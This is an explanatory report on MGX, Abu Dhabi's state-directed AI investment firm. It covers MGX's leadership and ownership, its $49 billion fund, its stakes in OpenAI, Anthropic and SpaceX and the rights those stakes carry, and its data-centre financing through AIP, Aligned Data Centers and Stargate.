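# MGX, Abu Dhabi's state AI investor, and its stakes in US frontier AI companies

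## What MGX is, who controls it and whose money it invests

MGX is an investment company set up by the government of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It invests in companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models, in chipmakers, and in the data centres that AI developers use. It owns shares in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in Anthropic, which makes Claude, and in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which absorbed his AI company xAI in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are frontier labs, meaning companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Through MGX, a foreign state now has money in all three.

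Owning part of a company is different from having a say in how its managers run it. A shareholder with no formal say may still have influence, for instance because the company hopes it will invest more. Headlines about the size of MGX's investments tend not to distinguish between ownership, a formal say and influence.

### Founding and strategy

Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council announced the creation of MGX on 11 March 2024, the date on the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's president, had established the council seven weeks earlier, in January. The council that created MGX is also responsible for the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to Sharma's *Abu Dhabi sets up technology investment company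 MGX amid AI push*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) dates the idea for MGX to 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT.

MGX's founding statement, which the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 published in full as *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, lists three target areas. AI infrastructure covers data centres and the connections between them, and semiconductors covers the design and manufacture of logic and memory chips. "AI core technologies and applications" is much looser and includes models, software, data, life sciences and robotics.

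MGX's founding partners were Mubadala and G42. Mubadala is one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, with about $385 billion in assets. It knew the chip business well, having been a large investor in AMD and created the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries in 2009. G42 works in cloud computing, data centres and AI applications. The two had already built companies together, including the data-centre operator Khazna and the healthcare group M42.

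MGX has invested in rival AI labs. Semafor reports that its investment chief regards them as separate bets: OpenAI for consumers, Anthropic for business and xAI for robotics. But these companies compete for many of the same customers, and plain diversification would explain the purchases equally well. Some of MGX's other deals are harder to fit into these three categories. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) lists a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and a stake in the joint venture that kept TikTok running in the United States.

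### What kind of investor it is

A sovereign investor is one that a state owns or directs, and its aims may include policy as well as profit. The National calls MGX a "private investment firm", while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* calls it "state-owned". State direction is enough to meet the definition, and it is much easier to establish than ownership, because a government council founded MGX and a senior member of the government chairs it.

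MGX is a sovereign investor by any reasonable reading, partly because its aims go beyond returns. In the founding statement, the chairman described MGX as a "UAE national champion" and said it would strengthen the country's position as a home for technology talent, investors and entrepreneurs. A fund seeking only profit would have no reason to attract talent to the UAE. The profit motive can still be real, and investments that lose money would do little for Abu Dhabi's standing in AI.

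A classic sovereign wealth fund invests a state's surplus, often from oil. MGX invests state money too, but it also raises money from others. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, thinks this makes it look more like a global asset manager than a traditional Gulf fund. According to 卜, in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, MGX's founders designed it that way from the start.

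BlackRock, a private American asset manager and one of MGX's partners in financing data centres, describes itself as a fiduciary to investors, meaning it has a duty to put their interests first. A manager of other people's money in Abu Dhabi also has obligations to its clients. Unlike BlackRock's board, however, MGX's board answers to a government with its own AI strategy.

People also confuse MGX with G42, which has the same chairman. G42 runs AI businesses, while MGX buys stakes in businesses that others run. Their holdings in Khazna are typical of this split. G42 is the majority shareholder, and MGX and the American private equity firm Silver Lake hold minority stakes, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*.

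### Who decides

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan has chaired MGX since its founding. He is the president's brother, the UAE's national security adviser and one of Abu Dhabi's deputy rulers. A council he then chaired created MGX, and he also chairs G42. Magzter's *The Abu Dhabi fund helping bankroll Trump's $100 billion AI plan* values the wealth funds and companies under him at $1.5 trillion in total. They include the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign wealth fund. He chairs it, according to Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, a page on an anonymous website that is unreliable on much else.

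The combination of offices held by MGX's chairman matters more than any one of them. He advises the UAE's president on security, oversees a company that needs advanced American chips, and has a role in several other state funds. When he meets the head of an AI lab, the lab cannot easily tell which role he is acting in, and there may be no clear answer.

The vice-chairman is Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, the chief executive, previously headed Mubadala's direct investments business. The other directors in the founding statement were Jassem Al Zaabi, who chairs Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance, and Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42. Aletihad also lists Martin Edelman, an American lawyer who is G42's general counsel, in a report on a later board meeting. Each of these directors holds, or held until joining MGX, a senior post in Mubadala, G42 or the Abu Dhabi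 government. None of the published line-ups includes a director who would count as independent at a listed company.

Al Idrissi, the chief executive, and the staff select deals day to day. He also chairs the investment committee, according to Preqin's *MGX*, a profile in a database of private funds. In most investment firms, that committee votes on each deal before the firm invests. Semafor describes MGX's New York office as full of venture capital and private equity veterans.

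Besides setting a general direction, the board, chaired by the national security adviser, looks at individual stakes in frontier labs. At its second meeting of 2025 it "reviewed and endorsed" a series of large investments, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s 2nd board meeting of 2025* (2025). These included a further purchase of OpenAI shares and MGX's part in Silver Lake's acquisition of 51 per cent of Altera, a chip company. "Endorsed" could mean anything from a binding vote to ceremonial approval of deals already done.

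### Who owns it

MGX's legal ownership is much less clear than its leadership. The description "founding partner" doesn't specify how many shares Mubadala or G42 holds, or whether the government holds any directly.

The best lead on MGX's ownership is in US regulatory filings. Investment managers with American business file Form ADV with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and list their owners on it by percentage band. Altss' *MGX*, a page in a commercial database, gives an SEC adviser record for the firm. Ithildin purports to summarise the ownership section of a July 2025 filing. According to that summary, two chains of companies, one leading up to Mubadala and the government of Abu Dhabi and the other to G42, meet in MGX Group Holding 1, which owns at least 75 per cent of MGX Fund Management Limited, the firm that manages the money.

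Ithildin lists each chain's share of the holding company in the 50 to 75 per cent band. Two owners can each hold at least half only if they hold exactly half, so Mubadala and G42 are equal partners if the site copied the bands correctly. But the same page elsewhere lists Mubadala at 75 per cent or more at every level, which cannot also be right. An equal split is plausible, but it is a guess from a poor source. Up to a quarter of the management company has no named owner, and according to the site, MGX asked the SEC to keep some further ownership information confidential.

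How ownership is divided between Mubadala and G42 probably matters little for control. The government owns Mubadala and Tahnoon chairs G42, so the same small circle is in charge under any split. The division does complicate the label "state-owned". Silver Lake has a minority stake in G42, according to MEED, so if G42 owns half of MGX's holding company, a private American firm indirectly owns a small share of it.

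### Whose money it is

Owning a fund's manager is also different from owning the fund's assets. The money initially came from the state. Caproasia's *Abu Dhabi AI & Technology Investment Group MGX Raised $50 Billion* attributes the launch capital to the Abu Dhabi government, and Quartr's summary of Mubadala's 2024 results, *Mubadala (MUBADALA) H2 2024 earnings summary* (2025), lists "MGX I LP" among that year's investments.

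MGX then sought money from outside investors. On 1 July 2026 it announced that its first fund, MGX Fund I, had closed at $49 billion, above its $45 billion target. The fund had by then invested in 14 companies. Its investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Dina describes them as regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and other large institutions, and says this was the first time Abu Dhabi had relied on outside investors in this way.

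The announcement, at least as The National reports it, does not include how much each investor contributed. "Regional sovereign wealth funds" could include Abu Dhabi's own. The public description would fit if Mubadala and its sister funds supplied most of the $49 billion and outside investors added little. It would also fit if they supplied only a tenth, in which case MGX has become mainly a manager of other people's money.

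The public register of funds kept by Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the emirate's financial centre, lists *MGX Fund ILP* (probably "Fund I LP" with a space missing) as a private limited partnership managed by MGX Fund Management Limited. In a limited partnership, each investor, known as a limited partner, promises a sum called a commitment. The manager calls in the cash gradually as it finds investments, so a $49 billion fund need not have $49 billion in the bank. The limited partners can lose no more than they put in. In exchange, they stay out of management, so the manager picks the companies, negotiates the terms, casts any votes that come with the shares and decides when to sell. It normally takes an annual fee and a share of the profits.

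A pension fund with money in MGX Fund I has a financial interest in whatever the fund buys but no say in those companies. Outside money lets Abu Dhabi's chosen managers invest more without sharing decisions. But limited partners usually negotiate restrictions on what a manager may buy, and they can sue one that abuses its position or decline to join its next fund. A manager that passed up good returns to please its government would find it harder to raise another $49 billion. These constraints are weaker when the manager and the investor are close, and here they can be very close. Al Mubarak is vice-chairman of MGX and also runs Mubadala, which supplied money for it to invest.

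The ADGM register lists a second partnership, *MGX I CO-INVESTMENT LP*, with the same manager and founding date, 8 May 2024. Firms generally use a co-investment vehicle to let selected investors put extra money into a particular deal alongside the main fund. The total invested in an MGX deal can therefore be larger than the main fund's share.

MGX wants to have more than $100 billion in assets under management, the value of everything a firm manages, whether the money is its own or its clients'. It could reach that figure by raising new funds or if the shares it already holds rise in value. Semafor reports that MGX aims to complete about $10 billion of deals a year, and another source gives $10 billion as a ceiling for the next few years. At that rate, $49 billion would last about five years, a normal period for a private fund to invest its money.

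This figure is easy to confuse with another $100 billion figure. Sergie (2026) notes in *Abu Dhabi’s ADGM now holds more than $100B in AI money* that in September 2026 ADGM reported more than $100 billion of AI capital across the whole financial centre, with MGX's fund the largest. That fund makes up about half of the total. Dina (2026) points out in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* that ADGM's own release describes the money both as deployed and as held. The difference matters because much of a young fund is money that investors have promised but not yet paid in.

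### Funding rounds, valuations and co-leads

An investor usually buys a stake in a frontier lab through a funding round, in which a private company (one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange) sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price. The letters in names like "Series G" and "Series H" mark the order of the rounds.

The price of one share multiplied by the number of shares gives the company's valuation. If the valuation includes the new money, the stake an investor buys is the amount invested divided by the valuation. At the $300 billion valuation of OpenAI's 2025 round, $3 billion would buy 1 per cent. Later rounds create more shares, so an investor's percentage shrinks unless it buys enough of them. If a company raises $30 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, new money included, a tenth of its shares are new, and an investor that had 1 per cent before and bought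 nothing has 0.9 per cent afterwards.

The lead investor in a round negotiates the price and terms, and usually buys one of the larger portions. Others then buy on the same terms. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) reports that MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, but only participated in xAI's $20 billion round in January and Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. Co-leads share the lead investor's role, so each has some influence over the terms. The role does not in itself bring votes or a board seat, and it is little guide to how much an investor paid, since several firms can co-lead the same round.

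## Shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and the rights they carry

Seven months after it was founded, MGX made its first investment in a frontier lab by joining OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. Two years later it had bought OpenAI shares six times and also owned stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX. The table shows the total amount from all investors in each deal, and MGX's share of most deals is undisclosed.

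| Date | Company | Deal | Size of whole deal | Valuation | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Funding round | $6.6bn | $157bn | Participant |
| December 2024 | xAI | Series C | $6bn | Not announced | Participant |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Funding round | $40bn | $300bn | Participant |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Sale of existing shares by staff | $6.6bn | $500bn | Buyer |
| January 2026 | xAI | Series E | $20bn | Not announced | Participant |
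| February 2026 | Anthropic | Series G | $30bn | $380bn | Co-lead |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Funding round | $122bn | $852bn | Co-lead |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Series H | $65bn | $965bn | Participant |
| June 2026 | SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Flotation | $75bn | $1.77tn | Existing shareholder through xAI |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Flotation | $93.5bn | About $1.5tn | Bought more shares |

### The purchases

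The table's list of MGX's OpenAI purchases is incomplete. Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that MGX's board described the March 2026 purchase as its "fifth follow-on". A follow-on is a further purchase by an existing shareholder, so MGX must have bought six times, but the table has only four. The two missing purchases may include secondary transactions, which The National (2026) mentions without dates. In a secondary transaction, an investor buys existing shares from staff or an earlier investor, so OpenAI gets no new money and has less reason to care who the buyer is.

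The Abu Dhabi Media Office described the purchase at the $300 billion valuation only as "an additional major investment". Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, was more open about its investment in xAI. Hancock (2026) reports in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* that Humain put $3 billion into the $20 billion Series E. Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder. MGX took part in the same round but did not disclose how much it invested.

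Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Joins Silver Lake in Deal for Intel’s Altera* (2025) had already listed xAI among the start-ups MGX had backed. Soon after the Series E, SpaceX absorbed xAI in a merger that valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at about $250 billion. Former xAI shareholders therefore received about a fifth of the combined company, so an investor with 1 per cent of xAI ended up with about 0.2 per cent of SpaceX. SpaceX went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That October, MGX's board discussed its "investment in SpaceX", which could mean the converted xAI shares, new ones, or both.

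MGX played a smaller part in the Anthropic rounds than the headlines suggest. Two days before the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars". Even $900 million would have been 3 per cent of the $30 billion Anthropic raised. MGX co-led the round with at least four other firms, which EnterpriseAM names as D.E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund and Iconiq. In May, Anthropic (2026) listed four firms as leads and six more as co-leads, and put MGX among 18 other "significant investors".

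Anthropic then floated on Nasdaq in November. It priced the shares at $83 each, and the company and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion of them, including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). MGX bought some, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026).

### How big the Anthropic stake is

After the first day of trading, on 19 November, an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on the Anthropic shares it still held. The spokesperson based the figure on the closing price of $97.17 but did not say how many shares MGX held or what it had paid for them.

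The stake must be worth at least $20 billion, because the gain is its value minus what MGX paid for it. At $97.17 a share, that is about 206 million shares.

Converting this to a percentage requires the total number of shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, citing Anthropic's final prospectus, that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 per cent of the company. That implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares, of which MGX has at least 1.5 per cent. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, presumably because it includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue to staff and holders of convertible notes. On that count, MGX's minimum is about 1.1 per cent.

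界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) describes MGX as one of Anthropic's largest institutional shareholders, excluding founders and strategic investors. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so MGX may hold a stake nearly as large as each of theirs, or larger.

The gain is hard to reconcile with the reported size of MGX's February investment. At $97.17 a share, Anthropic's valuation was about $1.76 trillion, 4.6 times its $380 billion valuation in February. If MGX had bought its whole stake in that round, each dollar invested could have gained at most about $3.60, so a gain of $20 billion would have required an investment of at least $5.5 billion.

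That minimum is too high, because Anthropic issued new shares after February and its share price rose by less than its valuation. Forge Global, a marketplace for private companies' shares, lists the price per share as $259.14 for the February round and $589.01 for the May round. Anthropic appears to have split each share into ten before its flotation, since the May price implies only about 1.6 billion shares. Dividing the February and May prices by ten makes them comparable with the flotation price.

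| When MGX, or a related buyer, could have bought | Price per share after the split | Gain by 19 November on each dollar invested |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, from the FTX estate | $3.00 | $31.40 |
| February 2026, Series G | $25.91 | $2.75 |
| May 2026, Series H | $58.90 | $0.65 |
| November 2026, flotation | $83.00 | $0.17 |

At the February share price, MGX would have had to invest about $7.3 billion to gain $20 billion, almost a quarter of the round. An investment of $900 million would have gained only about $2.5 billion. To gain the rest from the May round, MGX would have had to invest about $27 billion, more than half of that round's new money. The flotation was too recent to add much. So either MGX paid far more in February than Bloomberg's sources expected, or most of the gain comes from shares it got earlier and more cheaply.

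MGX's February investment may well have grown after Bloomberg's report, which came out before the terms were final, as the round went from "more than $20 billion" to $30 billion. But $7.3 billion would be about 15 per cent of MGX's $49 billion fund, a lot to put into one purchase. It seems more likely that MGX bought shares at lower prices, and its spokesperson said that buying over several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive.

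### When MGX first bought Anthropic shares

The date of MGX's first purchase of Anthropic shares is unknown. Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX first board meeting of 2026* (2026) calls the February 2026 purchase a "follow-on", and Varghese writes that MGX had a stake by then. But EnterpriseAM reported that month that Qatar's sovereign fund had been Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer.

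EnterpriseAM's account omits a deal from two years earlier. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, it owned a large stake in Anthropic. Its bankruptcy administrators sold most of that stake in March 2024, and Anthropic received none of the proceeds. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, a subsidiary of Mubadala. CoinDesk (2024) reported that ATIC agreed to pay $500 million for 16,664,167 shares, more than half of the $884 million sale. *FTX estate selling majority stake in AI startup Anthropic for $884 million* (Sigalos, 2024) also reports that most of the shares were going to the UAE.

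After a ten-for-one split, those shares would number about 167 million and be worth about $16.2 billion at the November close. If they had passed to MGX at their original cost, they would account for $15.7 billion of its $20 billion gain. Investments in the high hundreds of millions of dollars in February and less than $3 billion in May would account for the rest. The timing also fits a transfer, since Abu Dhabi had created MGX, with Mubadala as a founding partner, less than two weeks before the sale became public, and new investment firms often start with holdings from their founders.

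However, it is not known whether the shares passed to MGX. Mubadala may have kept or sold them. MGX could also have bought shares directly from Anthropic in the second half of 2025, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a memo that the company would seek Gulf money. At the September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, MGX would have had to invest at least $2 billion to account for most of the gain.

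MGX may soon have to disclose how many Anthropic and SpaceX shares it holds. US rules require investment managers with more than $100 million in American-listed shares to report those holdings every quarter. If the rule applies to MGX and it first crossed the threshold in 2026, its first report is due by mid-February 2027. The report would not show what MGX paid for the shares or how it acquired them.

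### What the shares allow MGX to do

All of these purchases give MGX an economic stake, so it gains or loses as the company's value changes. Voting at shareholder meetings is a separate right, which companies can attach to some shares and not others. A board seat is stronger than a vote, because directors appoint the chief executive, approve major decisions and see internal papers. An investor without a seat can still negotiate access to information, typically regular financial statements while the company is private.

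A shareholder can have one of these rights without the others. Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic, all of it in non-voting stock. They also supply its computing power and resell its models, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that such arrangements give them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". They learn about Anthropic's business at least partly through these contracts, which a shareholder like MGX may not have.

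MGX's published statements on its investments mention no board seat at OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic. They do mention every round it co-led, so they would probably mention a seat if it had one.

**Anthropic.** Anthropic has the best-documented voting structure of the three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before a flotation, sets out five classes of shares:

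- Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each.
- Class N shares have the same claim on the company's value but normally no vote. Their holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.
- Class F is a single share belonging to a company that the seven co-founders own. It has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no economic value.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust generally elects a majority of the board.
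- Class E shares, for employees other than the co-founders, have votes on a few limited matters.

MGX's flotation shares are Class A, and its older ones probably are too, since MGX is not a business partner as Amazon is. Excluding Amazon's and Google's holdings, there are at most about 9.6 billion Class A shares, and MGX's 206 million would be roughly 2 per cent of them. Class A has 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so MGX has about 1 per cent of that vote.

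Even that 1 per cent has almost no practical effect, because the trust elects most of the directors and the founders' share is enough to elect the rest. According to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

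*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two exceptions. If the co-founders cannot reach a majority on how to use their special share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears if the company that owns it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. In either case Class A holders would decide general matters, but MGX would be a 2 per cent shareholder among many, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

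MGX also has a few ordinary legal rights. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. If such a company is listed, Delaware law lets anyone who holds at least $2 million of its shares sue to enforce that duty. MGX easily meets that threshold, as do many other investors. A prospectus must name holders of more than 5 per cent of a voting class, but MGX's stake appears too small for that rule to apply.

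A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Investors own shares in OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, but the foundation appoints its directors and can remove them. The foundation kept this power in the October 2025 restructuring, although it owned only about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

The terms of MGX's own shares are harder to establish. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, so the public cannot see any list of share classes or large shareholders it may contain. MGX may have some votes on matters that the law reserves for shareholders. As an investor in six deals, it probably also receives financial information that outsiders do not, which normally covers revenue, costs and forecasts but not unreleased models or research.

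**SpaceX.** MGX's xAI shares became a small stake in SpaceX, a much larger company that Elon Musk controls. Before going public in June, SpaceX adopted two classes of shares and gave Musk the class with extra votes. MGX can vote any ordinary shares it holds, but it cannot outvote him. Musk also controls xAI, which no longer has its own outside shareholders.

A stock market listing changes what MGX can do as a shareholder in both SpaceX and Anthropic. US rules restrict listed companies from giving important information to selected investors before everyone else, so any special access MGX had as a private shareholder has probably narrowed. MGX can, however, sell its shares on the open market once any agreement not to sell in the first months has expired. Selling a stake of 1 or 2 per cent might temporarily lower the share price, but it would not take cash out of the company.

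### Why MGX backs three rivals

MGX presents its holdings as a bet on AI as a whole. Its board statement of May 2026 describes a strategy "to back the most impactful AI platforms" while producing long-term economic value. MGX said that month's Anthropic round would support computing capacity and "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". Interpretability research studies how models arrive at their answers. This reason for investing in Anthropic does not explain why MGX also invested in its competitors.

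Diversification explains that better, and it has paid off. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in valuation, and an investor that had chosen only one lab in 2024 would probably have chosen OpenAI and missed the $20 billion gain. EnterpriseAM notes that people often see backing one lab as "taking sides", but MGX is not the only investor to back several. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

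The three companies compete, but Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX in the Colossus data centres that xAI built. MGX therefore owns a small part of both the tenant and the landlord. Its directors noted in October that SpaceX's revenue from such leasing was growing faster.

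## Financing data centres: the AI Infrastructure Partnership and Stargate

AI labs rent much of their computing capacity, as Anthropic does at Colossus. MGX also invests directly in this rental business by buying data-centre companies and promising money for new sites.

### How a landlord differs from a shareholder

Several companies can own parts of the same data centre. The landlord usually owns the land, the building, the cooling and the power connection, while the tenant or a cloud company supplies the chips. In September 2025, Seetharaman and Wang reported for Reuters that a new data centre was worth about $50 billion, including about $15 billion for land, buildings and standard equipment. Chips probably make up most of the rest, and they are harder to finance because nobody knows how long they will stay useful. The estimate appears to be for a site that draws one gigawatt (GW) of power,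 roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, since OpenAI was then planning to spend $500 billion on 10 GW.

A shareholder in OpenAI makes money if the company becomes more valuable, while its landlord collects rent and normally gets nothing extra if the next model succeeds. The landlord's main risk is that OpenAI runs out of money during a lease that may last 20 years. One person in the business told the Financial Times that they preferred Microsoft to OpenAI as a tenant because Microsoft was "more creditworthy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*.

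Owning a data centre gives the landlord no vote in the tenant's company, and usually no view of what the tenant runs on its machines. Any leverage comes from the lease and from the scarcity of alternatives. After signing, the landlord can raise the rent or evict the tenant only as the lease allows, so it has more leverage before signing or when the tenant wants to expand.

Computing capacity was so scarce in September 2025 that OpenAI delayed launching a product outside the United States. But a large lab can turn to other suppliers. OpenAI missed its 2025 target for capacity from SoftBank and Oracle, then turned to Amazon, Google and two chip companies, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. If a single data centre owner had withheld capacity, it would probably have delayed OpenAI and raised its costs, but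 not stopped it.

A contract can also reserve scarce capacity for a particular lab. Varghese reports that MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the French AI company Mistral plan to build up to 3 GW of data centre capacity in France, and that Mistral will get priority access. MGX therefore can't offer a rival the capacity that Mistral has the right to use first.

### The AI Infrastructure Partnership

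BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), Microsoft and MGX founded the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) in September 2024 to invest in data centres and their power supply. GIP is now part of BlackRock, so the four founders now belong to three groups. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, and xAI joined later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Groups including BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia, and xAI join forces*, but AIP's lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis count Nvidia as a founder in *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners* (2025).

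BlackRock can raise money from large institutions, and GIP has long owned power, transport and digital infrastructure. Microsoft and xAI use huge amounts of computing capacity, so they could be tenants as well as backers. Nvidia sells the chips, and Cisco, GE Vernova and NextEra are technology and power partners.

MGX mainly provides money, and other state-backed investors are involved too. INREV's *BlackRock consortium buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 billion deal* names the Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek, which Singapore's government owns.

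AIP aims to raise $30 billion of equity from its owners and borrow another $70 billion, for a total investment of $100 billion. If it succeeds, its owners will control $3.33 of assets for every dollar they put in. The lenders will receive interest and have first claim on the assets if the business fails. They can impose conditions on the loans, but they don't normally choose the managers.

Suppose the data centres earn $9 billion a year after running costs and the interest rate is 6 per cent. The lenders receive $4.2 billion and the owners keep $4.8 billion, a return of 16 per cent on their $30 billion. Without any borrowing, the return would be 9 per cent. Borrowing magnifies losses too. If income falls by a third, to $6 billion, the owners' return drops to 6 per cent. A 30 per cent fall in the value of the data centres would wipe out the owners' stake.

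The owners hold this control collectively. An investor that supplied $3 billion of the $30 billion would own a tenth of the equity, but the partnership's terms would determine how much influence it had over decisions. MGX's contribution to AIP is undisclosed, so the $100 billion target is a poor guide to how much MGX itself controls.

### The purchase of Aligned Data Centers

AIP's first investment was in Aligned Data Centers, a developer based in Dallas. In October 2025, AIP, MGX and GIP agreed to buy the whole company from Macquarie Asset Management and its co-investors (Essaid, *MGX, AIP and BlackRock's GIP to acquire Aligned Data Centres*, 2025). Aligned had only two working data centres and 0.085 GW of capacity when Macquarie bought into it in 2018 (Latham & Watkins, *Latham Advises on Completed US$40 Billion Sale of Aligned Data Centers*, 2026). In May 2026, The National expected the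 sale to close by the end of June, but it closed on 21 July.

Aligned Data Centers (2026) gave its enterprise value as about $40 billion. Enterprise value includes a company's debt as well as its shares, so the buyers probably paid much less for the shares. If the deal used the mix of debt and equity in AIP's target, the owners would need to supply only $12 billion. The actual mix and MGX's portion of the investment are undisclosed. MGX invested both directly and as a member of AIP, but Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) describes GIP as leading the group.

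Between the agreement and the completion, Aligned grew from 50 campuses with more than 5 GW to 51 campuses with more than 6.4 GW. Most are in the United States, with others in Brazil, Mexico and Chile. These totals include planned capacity, and much of the 6.4 GW is probably unbuilt. At $15 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and standard equipment, building it all would cost $96 billion, far more than the company is worth.

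The buyers committed a further $5 billion for expansion. If Aligned borrows in the same proportion as AIP plans to, it would have about $17 billion for construction, enough to build roughly 1.1 GW of data centre capacity, excluding the cost of chips.

The buyers own all of Aligned's shares, so they can replace its managers and decide where it builds. This gives them much more formal power over Aligned than MGX has over any frontier lab. But they have kept Aligned's chief executive, Andrew Schaap, and promised the company "operational independence".

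MGX also shares its power over Aligned with GIP and the other investors. If Abu Dhabi wanted Aligned to favour one lab for political reasons, MGX would probably need the other investors to agree, and they could lose rent if they did. It is also unclear how much frontier labs rent from Aligned, which did not name its tenants when the sale closed.

Aligned is only part of MGX's data-centre business. In May 2026 MGX's board projected that its portfolio companies would have more than 8 GW of contracted capacity by the end of the year, according to Sharjah24. That figure probably includes the full capacity of companies in which MGX has only a minority stake, and contracted capacity may not have been built yet.

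### What MGX promised to Stargate

Stargate began as a plan for a single company to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (21 January 2025), the partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The first equity investors were to be the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, the American cloud company Oracle, OpenAI and MGX.

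SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, was to be chairman. Oracle would help build and run the computing system with OpenAI and Nvidia. MGX's only role in the announcement was to provide equity.

The partners did not have $100 billion of their own money ready. SoftBank was to borrow part of it from outside lenders, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion and that OpenAI would own 40 per cent of the venture. If SoftBank owned the same share, at most a fifth was left for Oracle, MGX and anyone who joined later.

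Oracle and MGX were expected to invest $7 billion between them, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and SoftBank to both invest $19bn in Stargate*. The split is unknown, but MGX's expected share was below $7 billion, or less than 1.4 per cent of Stargate's headline $500 billion. The partners still had to find $55 billion of the first $100 billion.

No known public record shows that MGX paid any of this money. It may have paid privately, but the venture soon had little need for the money. The Decoder, citing The Information's reporting from February 2026, says that more than a year after the announcement the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had spent months arguing over who would do what. OpenAI then tried to build its own sites, but lenders would not finance a company with such heavy losses.

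The UAE separately promised to invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to advanced American chips and other technology. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, does not give an amount or connect the promise to MGX.

### Who pays for the American sites

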